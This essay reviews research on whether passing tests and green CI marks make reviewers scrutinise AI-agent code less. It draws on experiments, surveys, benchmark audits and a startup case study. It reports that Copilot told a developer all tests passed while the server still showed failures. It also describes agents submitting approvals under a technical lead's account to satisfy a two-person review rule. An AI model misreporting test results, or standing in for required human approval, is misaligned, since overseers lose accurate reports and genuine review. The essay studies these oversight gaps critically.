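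GPT-4 is also far behind current tools. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 1,000 open-source changes, each with a known bug. The best agent in July 2026 caught 71.9 percent of the bugs within its first five comments, compared with 47.7 percent for a model from February. Relying on a review from an agent like this does less harm on average than relying on one from GPT-4. But reviewers may also rely on it more, since it gives them fewer reasons to doubt it.

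*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers generally preferred to get the LLM's review upfront rather than ask for help when they wanted it. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. They may well have found the upfront review convenient, but their preference doesn't show whether it led them to miss more faults.

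A cue about one problem does not always distract reviewers from others. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which reviewers saw a colleague's comment that identified a bug. The comment reminded them to look for a kind of bug they usually ignored, and they found other kinds as often as before, though the experimenters had expected them to overlook those. A failing test might have the same effect if it prompts a reviewer to think of similar cases, but a pass doesn't identify a problem that could remind her of others.

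Reviewers in *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) used existing comments as a source of information but were wary that the comments could bias them.

### The order of the files

Fregnan and colleagues tested the effect of file order, a cue that contains no information about whether the code is correct. Code review tools usually sort files alphabetically. The researchers asked 106 developers to review a five-file change with one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped those two files for some of the developers.

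One of the bugs was much like the two-coupon fault. Customers at membership level 2 should have received a 10 percent discount, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4. Developers had 64 percent lower odds of finding this bug when its file came last rather than first. If half of them would find it in the first file, only about a quarter would find it in the last. The other bug was a missing line that made the program charge the wrong shipping cost to the UK, and the file's position made no detectable difference to whether developers found it.

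The experiment shows that the way a tool presents a change can affect how many faults people find, at least for some faults. That makes an effect of a green mark more plausible, especially since the mark gives reviewers an actual reason to search less. But reviewers may miss bugs in the last file because they are tired or have too much to remember, neither of which involves trusting a machine, so the 64 percent figure can't be used to predict the effect of a green mark.

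Fregnan and colleagues also analysed about 219,000 pull requests and found that files shown later received fewer comments. This matches the result for the discount bug, which reviewers found less often when its file was shown later. The match gives some support to using comments as a proxy for scrutiny, although the result for the shipping bug shows that fewer comments need not mean fewer defects found.

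### Labels about the author

A pull request may also show who or what wrote the code. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed revision, a small edit suggested in response to a review comment. Some revisions were correct and others weren't. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI.

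This experiment measured approvals, including approvals of incorrect code, which is close to what matters for escaped defects. Developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The researchers found no statistically supported effect of the label and no evidence that it changed the effect of complexity.

The result for complexity suggests that a green mark might do the most harm when the code is complex. Singh and colleagues had predicted the result because complex code is tiring and leaves people unsure, so they may rely more on rules of thumb and on whatever answer is already available. "It passed, so it's probably fine" is one such rule. If the explanation is right, a green mark should mislead reviewers more on the shop's pricing code than on a corrected spelling mistake. But nobody in the experiment saw a test result, so this remains a prediction.

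The lack of an effect from AI-authorship labels is weaker evidence about the effect of passing checks. A passing test gives a reviewer some evidence that a particular change works, while knowing that an AI wrote it doesn't tell her whether it works. She could sensibly ignore the label and still respond to the passing test.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* notes that other experiments on AI labels have had mixed results. In an earlier study of 37 students by Huang and colleagues, reviewers accepted changes somewhat less often when a label attributed them to a machine, in this case an automatic repair tool. Butler and colleagues used the commit message (the author's short description of the change) to tell engineers whether the author had used AI, and found no detectable effect on ratings or comments. Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, so such a message was not unusual.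 Reviewers who see green marks every day may likewise stop noticing them, or they may have learned to depend on them, but the experiment can't show which.

Reviewers can accept the same changes and still read them differently. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used eye tracking to measure the attention of 32 software practitioners. People wrote all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others.

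Participants fixated on labelled passages for longer, by up to 60 percent for more complex code. The researchers also measured the lengths of eye movements as a sign of how thoroughly people read, and these did not clearly change. The label was a block of text with a highlight around it and the code, so its appearance as well as its meaning may have attracted attention.

The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether participants found them. The experiment therefore shows that a small label can change how long people look at code, but not whether the extra time helps. The researchers also told participants that their performance would not be assessed, which may have made participants less careful than at work, and they deliberately left out tests. If a label that gives reviewers a reason for doubt makes them look longer, one that gives them a reason for confidence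 might make them look for less time. An eye-tracking study could test this directly with a green mark.

One eye-tracking study, by Bertram and colleagues, did include tests. Khojah and colleagues report that reviewers in that study shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a patch was automated. Perhaps they trusted its author less and wanted to see what the tests covered. In the coupon shop, this would help only if the reviewer noticed that no test used two coupons. If she just saw a long list of tests and felt reassured, looking at them would leave her less time to find the fault in the code.

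Eye tracking has also shown that developers often misreport what they look at. Butler and colleagues describe an experiment by Ford and colleagues in which every participant looked at the author's profile picture, but only 2 percent reported doing so. In Khojah and colleagues' study, 20 of the 32 participants reported using the same criteria for labelled and unlabelled code. Reviewers who say they ignore the green marks for passing checks may also be mistaken, even if they are sincere.

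### Badges on a project's front page

Badges are much further from the decisive experiment, because they describe a whole project and people see them when choosing software to use or contribute to. In *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding*, Trockman, Zhou and colleagues (2018) studied badges in 294,941 packages from npm, a large collection of reusable JavaScript code. They surveyed developers and checked whether packages with a given badge had the quality people associated with it, but they did not run an experiment.

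Packages with badges showing their build status or test coverage tended to have larger test suites, and their outside contributors were more likely to include tests with pull requests. After packages added a badge showing whether their dependencies were up to date, those dependencies became more current, and the improvement lasted. Popularity badges were associated with later growth in downloads.

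Badges that report the result of an analysis were more reliable than those that only state an intention, such as "pull requests welcome". A green mark is the first kind, since a server has to run the checks to produce it. But the study compared packages with and without a badge, and a package can display a build-status badge that is currently red. The results therefore show what kind of project tends to use badges, but not how often a change with a green mark is faulty.

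In the opinion survey, 88 percent of the 32 package maintainers who replied agreed that badges in general indicate quality, compared with 53 percent of the 57 contributors. Sixty-one percent of contributors said that badges did not influence their decision to contribute, although some expected an unconscious influence.

None of this measures over-trust. To measure it, researchers would have to compare people's confidence in a badge with the confidence it deserves, for example by asking them to choose between packages when the one with the better badges has a hidden fault. Nobody appears to have done so. Legay, Decan and Mens (2020), in *On the usage of badges in open source packages in GitHub*, analysed 14,592 packages but only "speculate" that contributors rely on badges when they choose projects.

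## How far should a pass lower a reviewer's guard?

A reviewer can reasonably read a change less carefully when it passes, because tests catch some faults and passing changes are therefore better on average than failing ones. She relies on the pass too much only if she relaxes more than it justifies. How much it justifies depends on how often changes are faulty, how many of the faults the tests catch, and how many of the rest she would catch herself.

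### The chance of a defect after a pass

Let p be the share of changes that have a defect, and s the share of those defects that the tests catch. Assume for now that a change has at most one defect and that sound changes always pass. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the chance that a passing change is defective:

P(defect | pass) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

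Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 changes at the coupon shop are defective (p = 0.3) and that the tests catch 60 percent of the defects (s = 0.6). The tests stop 180 defective changes and let through the other 120, along with the 700 sound ones. Of the 820 changes that pass, 14.6 percent are defective, so a pass roughly halves the chance of a defect. If the tests catch only 30 percent of the defects, 210 defective changes get through, and the chance falls only to 23.1 percent.

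In practice, sound changes sometimes fail. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, found that one archive of test results for AI-written bug fixes lists 10.7 percent of exact copies of the developers' own fixes as failures, although all of them should pass. If the shop's tests rejected sound changes that often, the chance of a defect after a pass would be 16.1 percent instead of 14.6, because fewer sound changes would pass.

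### Which defects become less likely?

The chance of a defect halves only because the tests remove the defects they can catch. Before the tests run, 120 of the 1,000 changes (12 percent) have a defect that the tests miss. After a pass, the same 120 are among 820 changes (14.6 percent). The reviewer therefore has no reason to look less hard for these defects after a pass.

The small rise comes from assuming that no change has two defects. If careless authors tend to make both kinds of mistake, a pass is also a sign of a careful author, and the chance of a defect that the tests don't cover may fall a little. In either case, the pass justifies substitution but very little crowding out.

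This is hard to put into practice. A reviewer can stop trying out the checkout by hand, but she can't easily read a loop only for the faults that the tests miss. If she has to choose between a full reading and none, a pass does make the reading less valuable. Suppose a full reading takes half an hour and finds half of all defects, and an escaped defect takes the shop ten hours to deal with. For a change with a 30 percent chance of a defect, the reading saves an average of 1.5 hours before she knows the test result and about 44 minutes after a pass, which is still more than the half hour it takes. For a safer change with a 12 percent chance, the saving drops from 36 minutes to about 16, so the pass is a good reason to skip the full reading.

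This calculation leaves out the benefits of review other than finding defects.

### When do checks do net harm?

Let r be the share of defects the reviewer catches, and assume authors properly repair every change that fails. Without checks, escaped defects make up a share p(1 − r) of all changes. With checks, the share is p(1 − s)(1 − r) if the reviewer reads just as carefully. With s = 0.6 and r = 0.5, escaped defects fall from 150 per 1,000 changes to 60.

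If the pass makes her less careful, her detection rate falls from r to some lower value r′. The checks do net harm only if more defects escape than without them:

(1 − s)(1 − r′) > 1 − r, or equivalently r′ < (r − s) / (1 − s)

| Share of defects the tests catch | Harm if she used to catch 50% | Harm if she used to catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | below about 29% | below about 71% |
| 60% | impossible | below 50% |

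If the tests catch at least as many defects as the reviewer would have caught without them, becoming less careful cannot let more defects through than before, because the tests alone would do as well as she used to even if she approved every passing change unread. The danger is therefore greatest where careful reviewers work with tests that catch few defects. If a reviewer used to catch 80 percent of defects and now relies on tests that catch 30 percent, she needs to become only slightly less careful for more defects to get through than before.

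Avoiding net harm is also a low standard. With s = 0.6, a fall in the reviewer's detection rate from 50 to 20 percent does no net harm, but 36 more defects per 1,000 changes escape than if the rate had stayed at 50 percent.

The condition also treats all defects as equally serious. Suppose each of the 180 defects that the tests can catch would take the shop one hour to deal with if it escaped, and each of the 120 that they miss would take ten. Without checks, a reviewer who catches half of each kind lets through 90 hours' worth of the minor defects and 600 hours' worth of the serious ones, or 690 hours in total. With checks, only serious defects escape, but they take more than 690 hours if her detection rate falls below about 42 percent. So harm is possible even though the tests catch 60 percent of the defects, because those defects account for only 13 percent of the hours that all 300 would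 take.

### When tests and reviewers miss the same defects

The figure of 60 escaped defects also assumes that the reviewer is as good at finding the defects the tests miss as the ones they catch. Without that assumption, the same two detection rates could leave anywhere from 0 to 120 escaped defects. Suppose she catches 150 of the 300 defects when she works without tests. If those include all 120 that the tests miss, none escape once the shop adds tests. If all 150 are among the 180 that the tests catch, 120 escape, because her review catches nothing the tests would miss.

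Human reviewers and human-written tests probably fall somewhere in between. Both find obvious faults more easily than obscure ones, but only a reviewer can question a requirement.

The overlap may be worse when an AI agent writes both the code and its tests, because the same misunderstanding about how coupons combine can end up in both. For such misunderstandings, s is close to zero however many tests the agent writes. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 33 studies and benchmarks, that a generated test can cover more behaviour and still share the misreading that produced the faulty code.

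Zietsman (2026) makes a similar argument about AI reviewers. If two checkers tend to fail on the same cases, the share of faults both miss is close to the share either misses alone, rather than the product of the two shares. Zietsman cites a 2025 study of test generation in which the errors of model-written tests clustered tightly, while human errors varied widely. The tests reflected the model's own mistakes and left out the wider range that people make.

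Zietsman's experiments suggest which errors models share. Claude reviewed five functions with textbook faults, such as a wrong leap-year rule, and found every fault in every run. A later experiment used code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular industry. One function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Three of the four AI tools missed this in all five runs, and Claude described the swapped values as the correct aviation rule each time. None of the four ever detected a violation of a rule about the order of medical diagnosis codes.

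These experiments are small, Zietsman chose the faults to suit the hypothesis, and the models were reviewing code rather than writing tests. Still, a model that defends the wrong fuel rule in a review would presumably also write a test based on it. A second model may help, since Gemini caught the swapped reserves every time, but using one didn't help with the diagnosis codes.

One safeguard is to run the agent's tests on the old code, where they should fail. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses this check in its benchmark to filter out tests that pass whatever the code does. The check doesn't catch a misunderstanding that the agent has built into both the code and the tests. For example, a test that expects the wrong price for two coupons fails on the old code, which can't handle coupons at all, and passes on the new code. A more demanding method is to run the tests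 on several correct and several incorrect solutions to the same problem and see whether the results distinguish the two groups. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates generated tests this way. This comes much closer to measuring s, but someone first has to establish which solutions are correct.

With agents, a reviewer can also easily count the same evidence twice. Many agents run the project's tests while they work and open a pull request only once the tests pass. If a reviewer knows from experience that 14.6 percent of an agent's pull requests are defective, that figure already reflects the tests. If she then sees the green mark and applies Bayes' rule again, she gets 6.4 percent. That is far too low, because the server has only repeated tests the agent had already run.

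### How often are passing changes wrong?

The best large measurement comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a description of the problem and writes a patch (a proposed code change), which the benchmark tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. They wrote stronger tests with the help of GPT-5 and ran them on the same patches. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8 percent.

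In one case, an agent had to send a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail if the password were stored as a number. Yu and colleagues read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

Just running more of the code did little to expose such faults. Tests written for lines no test had reached lowered the agents' scores by only about one point more than a first set of generated tests had. The scores fell another three points when Yu and colleagues deliberately wrote plausible but wrong patches and then designed tests to reject them.

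These results let us estimate p and s for a real agent. The top-ranked agent passed the original tests on 78.8 percent of the problems and the stronger tests on 62.2 percent. If the stronger tests are right, 37.8 percent of its patches were defective (p), the original tests caught 56 percent of those (s), and 21 percent of the patches that passed the original tests were defective. The invented values of p = 0.3 and s = 0.6 are fairly realistic, if slightly optimistic.

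But the stronger tests are sometimes wrong. Yu and colleagues derived them from the developers' fixes, so a test can reject a patch that solves the problem differently. They found such tests in 53 of the 500 problems and repaired them. If we ignore every rejection in those 53 problems, the tests still rejected 1,683 patches, or 15 percent.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, rechecked a sample of 90 of these verdicts, all on the web framework Django. They judged 8 of the 60 patches rejected by the stronger tests to be correct, and 3 of the 30 that had passed to be wrong. An AI model then compared the failing tests with the original problem descriptions and judged that, for 32 of the 55 patches still counted as wrong, the description didn't require what the test checked for. The true share of passing patches that fail to do what was asked could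 therefore be well below 20 percent. But maintainers may want some of these extra requirements met anyway, and even the stronger tests miss some faults.

The benchmark probably also overstates how well ordinary checks catch faulty changes. Its tests include those that a human developer wrote for the real fix, which the agent usually doesn't see. When an agent opens a pull request in a live project, nobody has written those tests yet, so the server runs only the project's older tests and any the agent has added. This means s is probably lower than 56 percent, and a pass should reassure a reviewer less.

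Shen and colleagues also measured how many of the wrong patches an AI reviewer would catch. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from autumn 2026, could run the code and write its own tests. At its high effort setting, it caught 30 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. If a sixth of passing patches are wrong, about 9 percent of the patches it approves will still be wrong. Two smaller models caught fewer. The reviewers were current but the patches came from older agents, so these results don't measure how often current agents produce wrong patches that pass.

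### Would maintainers merge them?

A patch can do exactly what the problem requires and still not be ready to merge. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2025) had an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests, 4 of which had passed, and judged none ready to merge. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and one had its main functionality wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four.

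In a larger study in March 2026, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by five models. The models date from mid-2024 to September 2025 and range from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. They were not told who had written which patches, and they accepted only 68 percent of the human-written ones, so METR scaled the models' results against this figure. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the models' patches that had passed the tests.

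The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, but others only because the code was badly written, so the rejected half weren't all defective. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human author can usually revise a change after a first review.

The maintainers had no CI results, but METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. Experienced reviewers can evidently reject many changes even when they know the changes have passed. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus for high-quality reviews, so they had more reason to be careful than a reviewer with a long queue. Since METR told them the same thing about every patch, the study can't show whether they would have rejected more without this information.

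Better agents don't necessarily make a pass more reassuring. In one of METR's comparisons, the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many problems moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Something similar could happen with defects, especially if developers train agents to pass tests. Suppose a new agent halves the share of defective changes from 30 to 15 percent, mostly by avoiding mistakes that tests catch, so that s falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The chance of a defect after a pass falls only from 14.6 to 12.4 percent, so a reviewer who relaxed in proportion to the agent's overall improvement would relax far too much.

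For newer models, the closest evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by the AI coding company Cognition. Open-source maintainers write its tasks and decide which faults would stop them from merging a solution. Solutions with any such fault score zero, and the rest earn points for quality. In June 2026, Lu and colleagues reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3 percent on the 100 hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version from October, reports scores of 45.5 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

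These scores include solutions that fail ordinary tests, so they can't be used to calculate how many passing changes are unmergeable, but they show that recent models still often fail to meet unstated requirements. For example, Cognition looks for agents that fix a bug where the task points it out but leave the same bug in neighbouring code, even though a test written for the reported bug would pass.

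Human changes have hidden faults too. When Cognition audited the solutions that the projects had merged, it often found that they mishandled subtle edge cases, and an AI agent discovered a security vulnerability in one of the solutions.

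## Do reviewers rely on passing tests when an agent wrote the change?

Reviewers say they rely on tests less when an AI wrote the change. In a 2026 survey, 239 software practitioners said what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it:

| Most common reason to approve | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
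| The reviewer can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| An explanation of the change | 15.9% | 8.8% |

These answers come from *Plausible Is Not Enough*. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues published the same 239 people's answers to other questions, so agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation. Of the respondents, 78 percent had already reviewed at least ten agent-authored pull requests, meaning ones whose code came mainly from an AI coding agent.

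About half of the respondents gave the same reason for human and agent authors. Among those who changed their answer, 44 moved from tests to their own reasoning and six moved the other way.

Even the 41 percent would not approve a change just because its checks passed. The option they chose described tests that cover the risky behaviour, and checks can pass without such tests. A reviewer would have to know that those tests exist.

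Another question, which addressed passing tests more directly, asked respondents to tick all the methods they use to check complicated logic. For AI-written code, 15.0 percent ticked trusting the AI's output if the tests pass. The matching option for human authors was trusting the author's reasoning, which 52.6 percent ticked. Because that option didn't mention tests, the gap between the two figures can't show that passing tests reassure reviewers less when the author is an AI.

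Respondents were less willing to accept tests as grounds for approval when AI wrote the code, but they used tests more. When checking complicated logic, 65.0 percent run or inspect the tests for AI-written code, compared with 52.1 percent for human-written code. They also ranked checking tests and running the code locally higher among the activities that take up their review time.

Some respondents had become warier of tests in particular. One no longer just skims added tests, because AI writes them in huge numbers and they may check nothing of substance while making the coverage figures look perfect. But only 25 of the 158 people who described AI changes as harder to approve mentioned weak or misleading tests and other evidence, while 64 mentioned the AI's lack of knowledge of the project.

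### Changes that have already passed

Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed CI. They asked about eight types of change, first with a human author and then with an AI. The first two columns show the share who answered "likely" or "very likely", and the last shows how many rated the AI's change lower than the human's.

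| Type of change | Human author | AI author | Rated AI lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | 40.2% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 50.2% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% | 33.9% |
| Refactoring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% | 61.1% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 54.0% |
| Concurrency | 12.1% | 11.3% | 49.0% |
| Login and security | 8.4% | 5.4% | 17.2% |
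| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |

Whether people would accept a change once it passes its tests depends more on the type of change than on who wrote it. Nearly everyone would accept a human's cleanup once it had passed, but only about one in eight would accept a human's complex new feature on that basis. Very few people say a pass is enough for a hard change, whether a human or an agent wrote it.

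The gap between human and AI authors is largest for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Passing tests ought to be unusually informative here, because the old tests check behaviour that should stay the same. But they cover only what somebody thought to test, and respondents seem less willing to assume that an AI has preserved the rest than that a human has.

The reported gaps are probably larger than the real ones. The questions about human authors always came first, so people may have exaggerated the contrast when they reached the AI version. The AI version also emphasized the need for a human explanation more. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences as an upper limit on the effect of authorship. The whole questionnaire used this order, so the answers about sufficient grounds for approval may have the same problem. Experiments that changed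 only the authorship label on the code have mostly found little or no difference in what reviewers accept, which is another reason to suspect that asking people to compare the two cases contributed to the gaps.

Two thirds of respondents (66.5 percent) also said they require an AI's change to pass CI or tests before they review it. This spares them from reading broken changes, but it means they always see a pass before they start reading. If seeing a pass makes people search less, reviewers with this rule are exposed to that effect on every agent-written change they read.

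### What tests come with an agent's change?

Agents' pull requests include tests more often than humans' do, at least in projects that receive both. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) compared 1,454 pairs of pull requests, one by an agent and one by a human. The two in each pair came from the same project, were opened within 90 days of each other, and were roughly matched on size. Of the agents' pull requests, 32.5 percent included tests, compared with 23.7 percent of the humans'. The agents' pull requests came from AIDev, a public collection of five coding agents' work, which several of the studies below also use.

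Dautovi and Wu asked whether the tests suited the change. They used the V-model, an engineering scheme that pairs each level of design with a kind of test. In the coupon shop, a new discount function needs a unit test, which checks that function alone. A change to how the checkout sends prices to the payment service needs an integration test, which checks that the two parts work together. The other two pairs match requirements with evidence that the change meets them, and system design with a test of the whole system.

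They predicted that agents would more often leave work without matching evidence. Using their tool, they found that agents did so less often for all four pairs, by 3.3 to 13.3 percentage points, although the difference for integration tests was not statistically significant.

The tool is too unreliable to settle the question. A language model judged three of the four pairs, and its agreement with human labels ranged from 4 to 60 percent, below the 80 percent minimum the researchers had set in advance. The two people who supplied the labels agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.154, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers reran the tool on the same pull requests, a quarter of the verdicts about individual pairs changed.

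A fixed rule decided the fourth pair, unit tests, so those verdicts were the same on every run. But under that rule, an existing test file with a similar name counts as evidence, so the coupon change would probably count as tested if the project already had a file of coupon tests, even if none of them used two coupons.

Agents linked their pull requests to a description of the original problem in 29.7 percent of cases, compared with 11.6 percent for humans. When Dautovi and Wu controlled for these links, the presence of tests, and size, the agents' advantage in matched evidence shrank by 34 to 60 percent, and for unit tests it could have been zero. The language model may therefore have counted some better presentation as better verification. A hurried human reviewer could make the same mistake, though the study didn't test this.

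### Who reviews agents' pull requests?

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-authored pull requests from AIDev, all in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61.4 percent had no recorded review, 23 percent were reviewed only by other agents, and 16 percent had a human take part in review.

These figures sound alarming, but they have no human comparison. Duma and colleagues made one by looking only at projects for which they had pull requests by both agents and humans:

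| Recorded review | 9,616 by agents | 5,574 by humans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Agents only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Agents and humans | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Humans only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In these projects, agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to be reviewed than humans' were. Humans took part in reviewing about 30 percent of each. The high overall share without review comes from the other projects, where about 74 percent of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. Many of those projects may have one main developer, who wouldn't write review comments to herself. Whether a pull request gets reviewed depends much more on the kind of project than on whether an agent or a human wrote it.

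The main weakness of these figures is that Duma and colleagues counted any pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had read it carefully.

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by inspecting 364 merged pull requests by hand, after excluding those that only bots had reviewed. In 79.1 percent, they saw no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or added a correction. In 15.4 percent, a reviewer had done one or the other, and in the rest the record was unclear.

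The average combines very different rates for different agents. Reviewers visibly intervened in 29 of the 49 merged pull requests by Copilot but in only one of the 167 by OpenAI Codex. This gap more likely comes from how people use the two agents than from how much correction their code needed. A developer might correct an agent's work privately before opening the pull request, or make all the corrections publicly afterwards.

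When reviewers did intervene, they commonly dealt with missing tests, CI configuration or project conventions, and less often with what the code was supposed to do. They may have focused more on getting the checks in order than on looking for faults the checks would miss, or the code may have mostly worked.

### Is review of agents' changes increasing?

Some of the low figures may be out of date. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that more than half of the agent-authored pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the level for human authors, about 14 percent.

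This 14 percent is hard to reconcile with the table above, in which about 69 percent of humans' pull requests had no recorded human review. The two studies used different datasets, and one included only merged changes. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a review, since Duma and colleagues exclude silent approvals.

The paper also describes an earlier study that found the opposite trend in individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real. Projects may have started requiring someone to review every agent's change, while reviewers have gradually come to expect the changes to be fine. That would fit research on automation bias, in which people learned to rely on a signal that was usually right.

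When an agent wrote the change, it is unclear who counts as a reviewer. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add coupons to a shop's software, then reads the result and merges it. She has examined code that she didn't write, as a reviewer does, but she also chose the task and gave the instructions, so she may share the agent's misunderstanding of what the shop wants, as an author would. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that agents' changes get more independent review than humans' changes if researchers treat the developer who invoked the agent as a reviewer, and less if they treat her as the author. For 40.1 percent of the agents' pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the change. The comparable figure for human authors was 21.5 percent.

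### More rounds but fewer comments

According to Rahman and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found less discussion of agents' pull requests, both in total and per line of code. These seemingly contradictory findings are compatible for three reasons.

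First, more rounds of review don't necessarily mean more comments. When a human colleague writes the coupon code, the shop's reviewer might send five comments at once and get back a version that addresses them all, which is one round. When an agent writes it, she might ask for one change, look at the result a few minutes later, and repeat this twice, which makes three rounds with three comments. An agent replies quickly and she doesn't have to worry about interrupting it, so she has little reason to save up her comments.

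Second, a study of conversations leaves out changes that nobody discussed. Suppose the shop receives 100 pull requests from humans and 100 from agents. Reviewers discuss 70 of the human changes for an average of 2 rounds each and 50 of the agent changes for an average of 2.24 rounds each. Among the discussed changes, agent changes get 12 percent more rounds each on average, but they get fewer rounds in total, 112 compared with 140 for human changes.

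Third, it matters who wrote the comments. The counts published by Duma and colleagues make it possible to calculate averages for the projects with both kinds of author:

| Comments per pull request (calculated) | By agents | By humans |
|---|---|---|
| All comments, including those by agents | 2.40 | 1.79 |
| All comments by humans | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Comments by humans, without commands to agents or other tools | 0.43 | 0.74 |

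An agent's pull request gets about a third more comments overall, but about 40 percent fewer human comments that aren't commands (the last row). A researcher could therefore conclude that agents' changes receive more attention or much less, depending on which comments they counted.

The last row probably exaggerates the shortfall. Duma and colleagues' software classified a comment as a command to an agent if it combined the agent's name with a verb such as "fix" or "test". If the reviewer told Copilot to fix the negative price that occurs with two coupons, the software would count her comment as a command, even though she had just found the most serious fault in the change. The row also includes remarks such as "thanks" and "looks good to me", which require no scrutiny.

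None of these counts separates changes that had passed their checks from those that hadn't. If an agent's change fails CI three times, it may need three more rounds, and a reviewer can request all of them without reading the code.

### Merging without a pass

Relying on passing tests requires waiting for them to pass, and many developers don't. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, studied agent-authored pull requests opened before August 2025. They compared core developers, roughly the most active fifth by their share of a project's pull requests and reviews, with everyone else, whom they call peripheral. They looked at the checks on changes where the same person had given the agent its task and merged the result:

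| Checks at the time of merging | Core developers | Peripheral developers |
|---|---|---|
| All passed | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Failed | 16.5% | 20.0% |
| None run | 11.2% | 19.1% |

The three categories leave out about a fifth of the cases, which may include cancelled or skipped checks. Even so, only about half of core developers' merges had a clean pass, and a smaller share of peripheral developers' merges did.

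Cynthia and colleagues conclude that core developers insist on successful checks more consistently than peripheral developers do. The difference is modest and may not reflect how careful people are. Peripheral developers may work on projects without CI, where there is no result to wait for. A failure can also be trivial or unrelated to the change.

In one case, a peripheral developer asked Copilot to move a set of interface tests to a new system, and the CI server reported failures. Copilot pushed a fix and commented that all tests were now passing, but the developer looked at the server's result and saw that there were still failures. After further attempts, the developer merged the change with two integration checks failing. An agent's statement that its tests pass is therefore much weaker evidence than the server's result.

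Merging without any checks is a different problem from crowding out, because the developer has no passing result to rely on. If she also doesn't read the code, it is merged unexamined. Some agents' changes in 2025 may have received little review because people trusted the agent or didn't care much about the change, regardless of what the tests showed.

In the same study, the developer who assigned the task also merged 6,337 (93 percent) of the 6,819 merged pull requests. Cynthia and colleagues had selected developers who use agents, so this figure doesn't describe open source as a whole. But it suggests that in this early period, the person who accepted an agent's change was usually the one who had asked for it.

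### How a startup approved its agents' changes

Public records rarely show what happened before an approval. Manji (2026) had access to much more for *Who Approved This?*, as the technical lead of the company studied, Bashi AI. The London startup builds software that analyses the financial documents of companies seeking credit. Over twelve weeks in 2026, its engineering team of Manji and two engineers merged 786 pull requests, at least 657 of which involved coding agents.

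The company was preparing for a security audit and wanted to prove that a second person approved every change. From 3 October, GitHub blocked any merge into the main code that lacked a passing test run or an approval from an account other than the author's. Over the next two weeks, developers and agents merged 263 changes, not counting automatic dependency updates, and all of them had both.

For 71 of the 263 (27 percent), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. The process worked like this:

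1. An engineer, usually with the help of an agent, wrote a change and opened a pull request.
2. One of Manji's agents reviewed the change.
3. The agent confirmed that the checks had passed on the latest version. In most cases it used a script that would approve only if every check had passed.
4. The agent submitted the approval, which GitHub recorded as Manji's.

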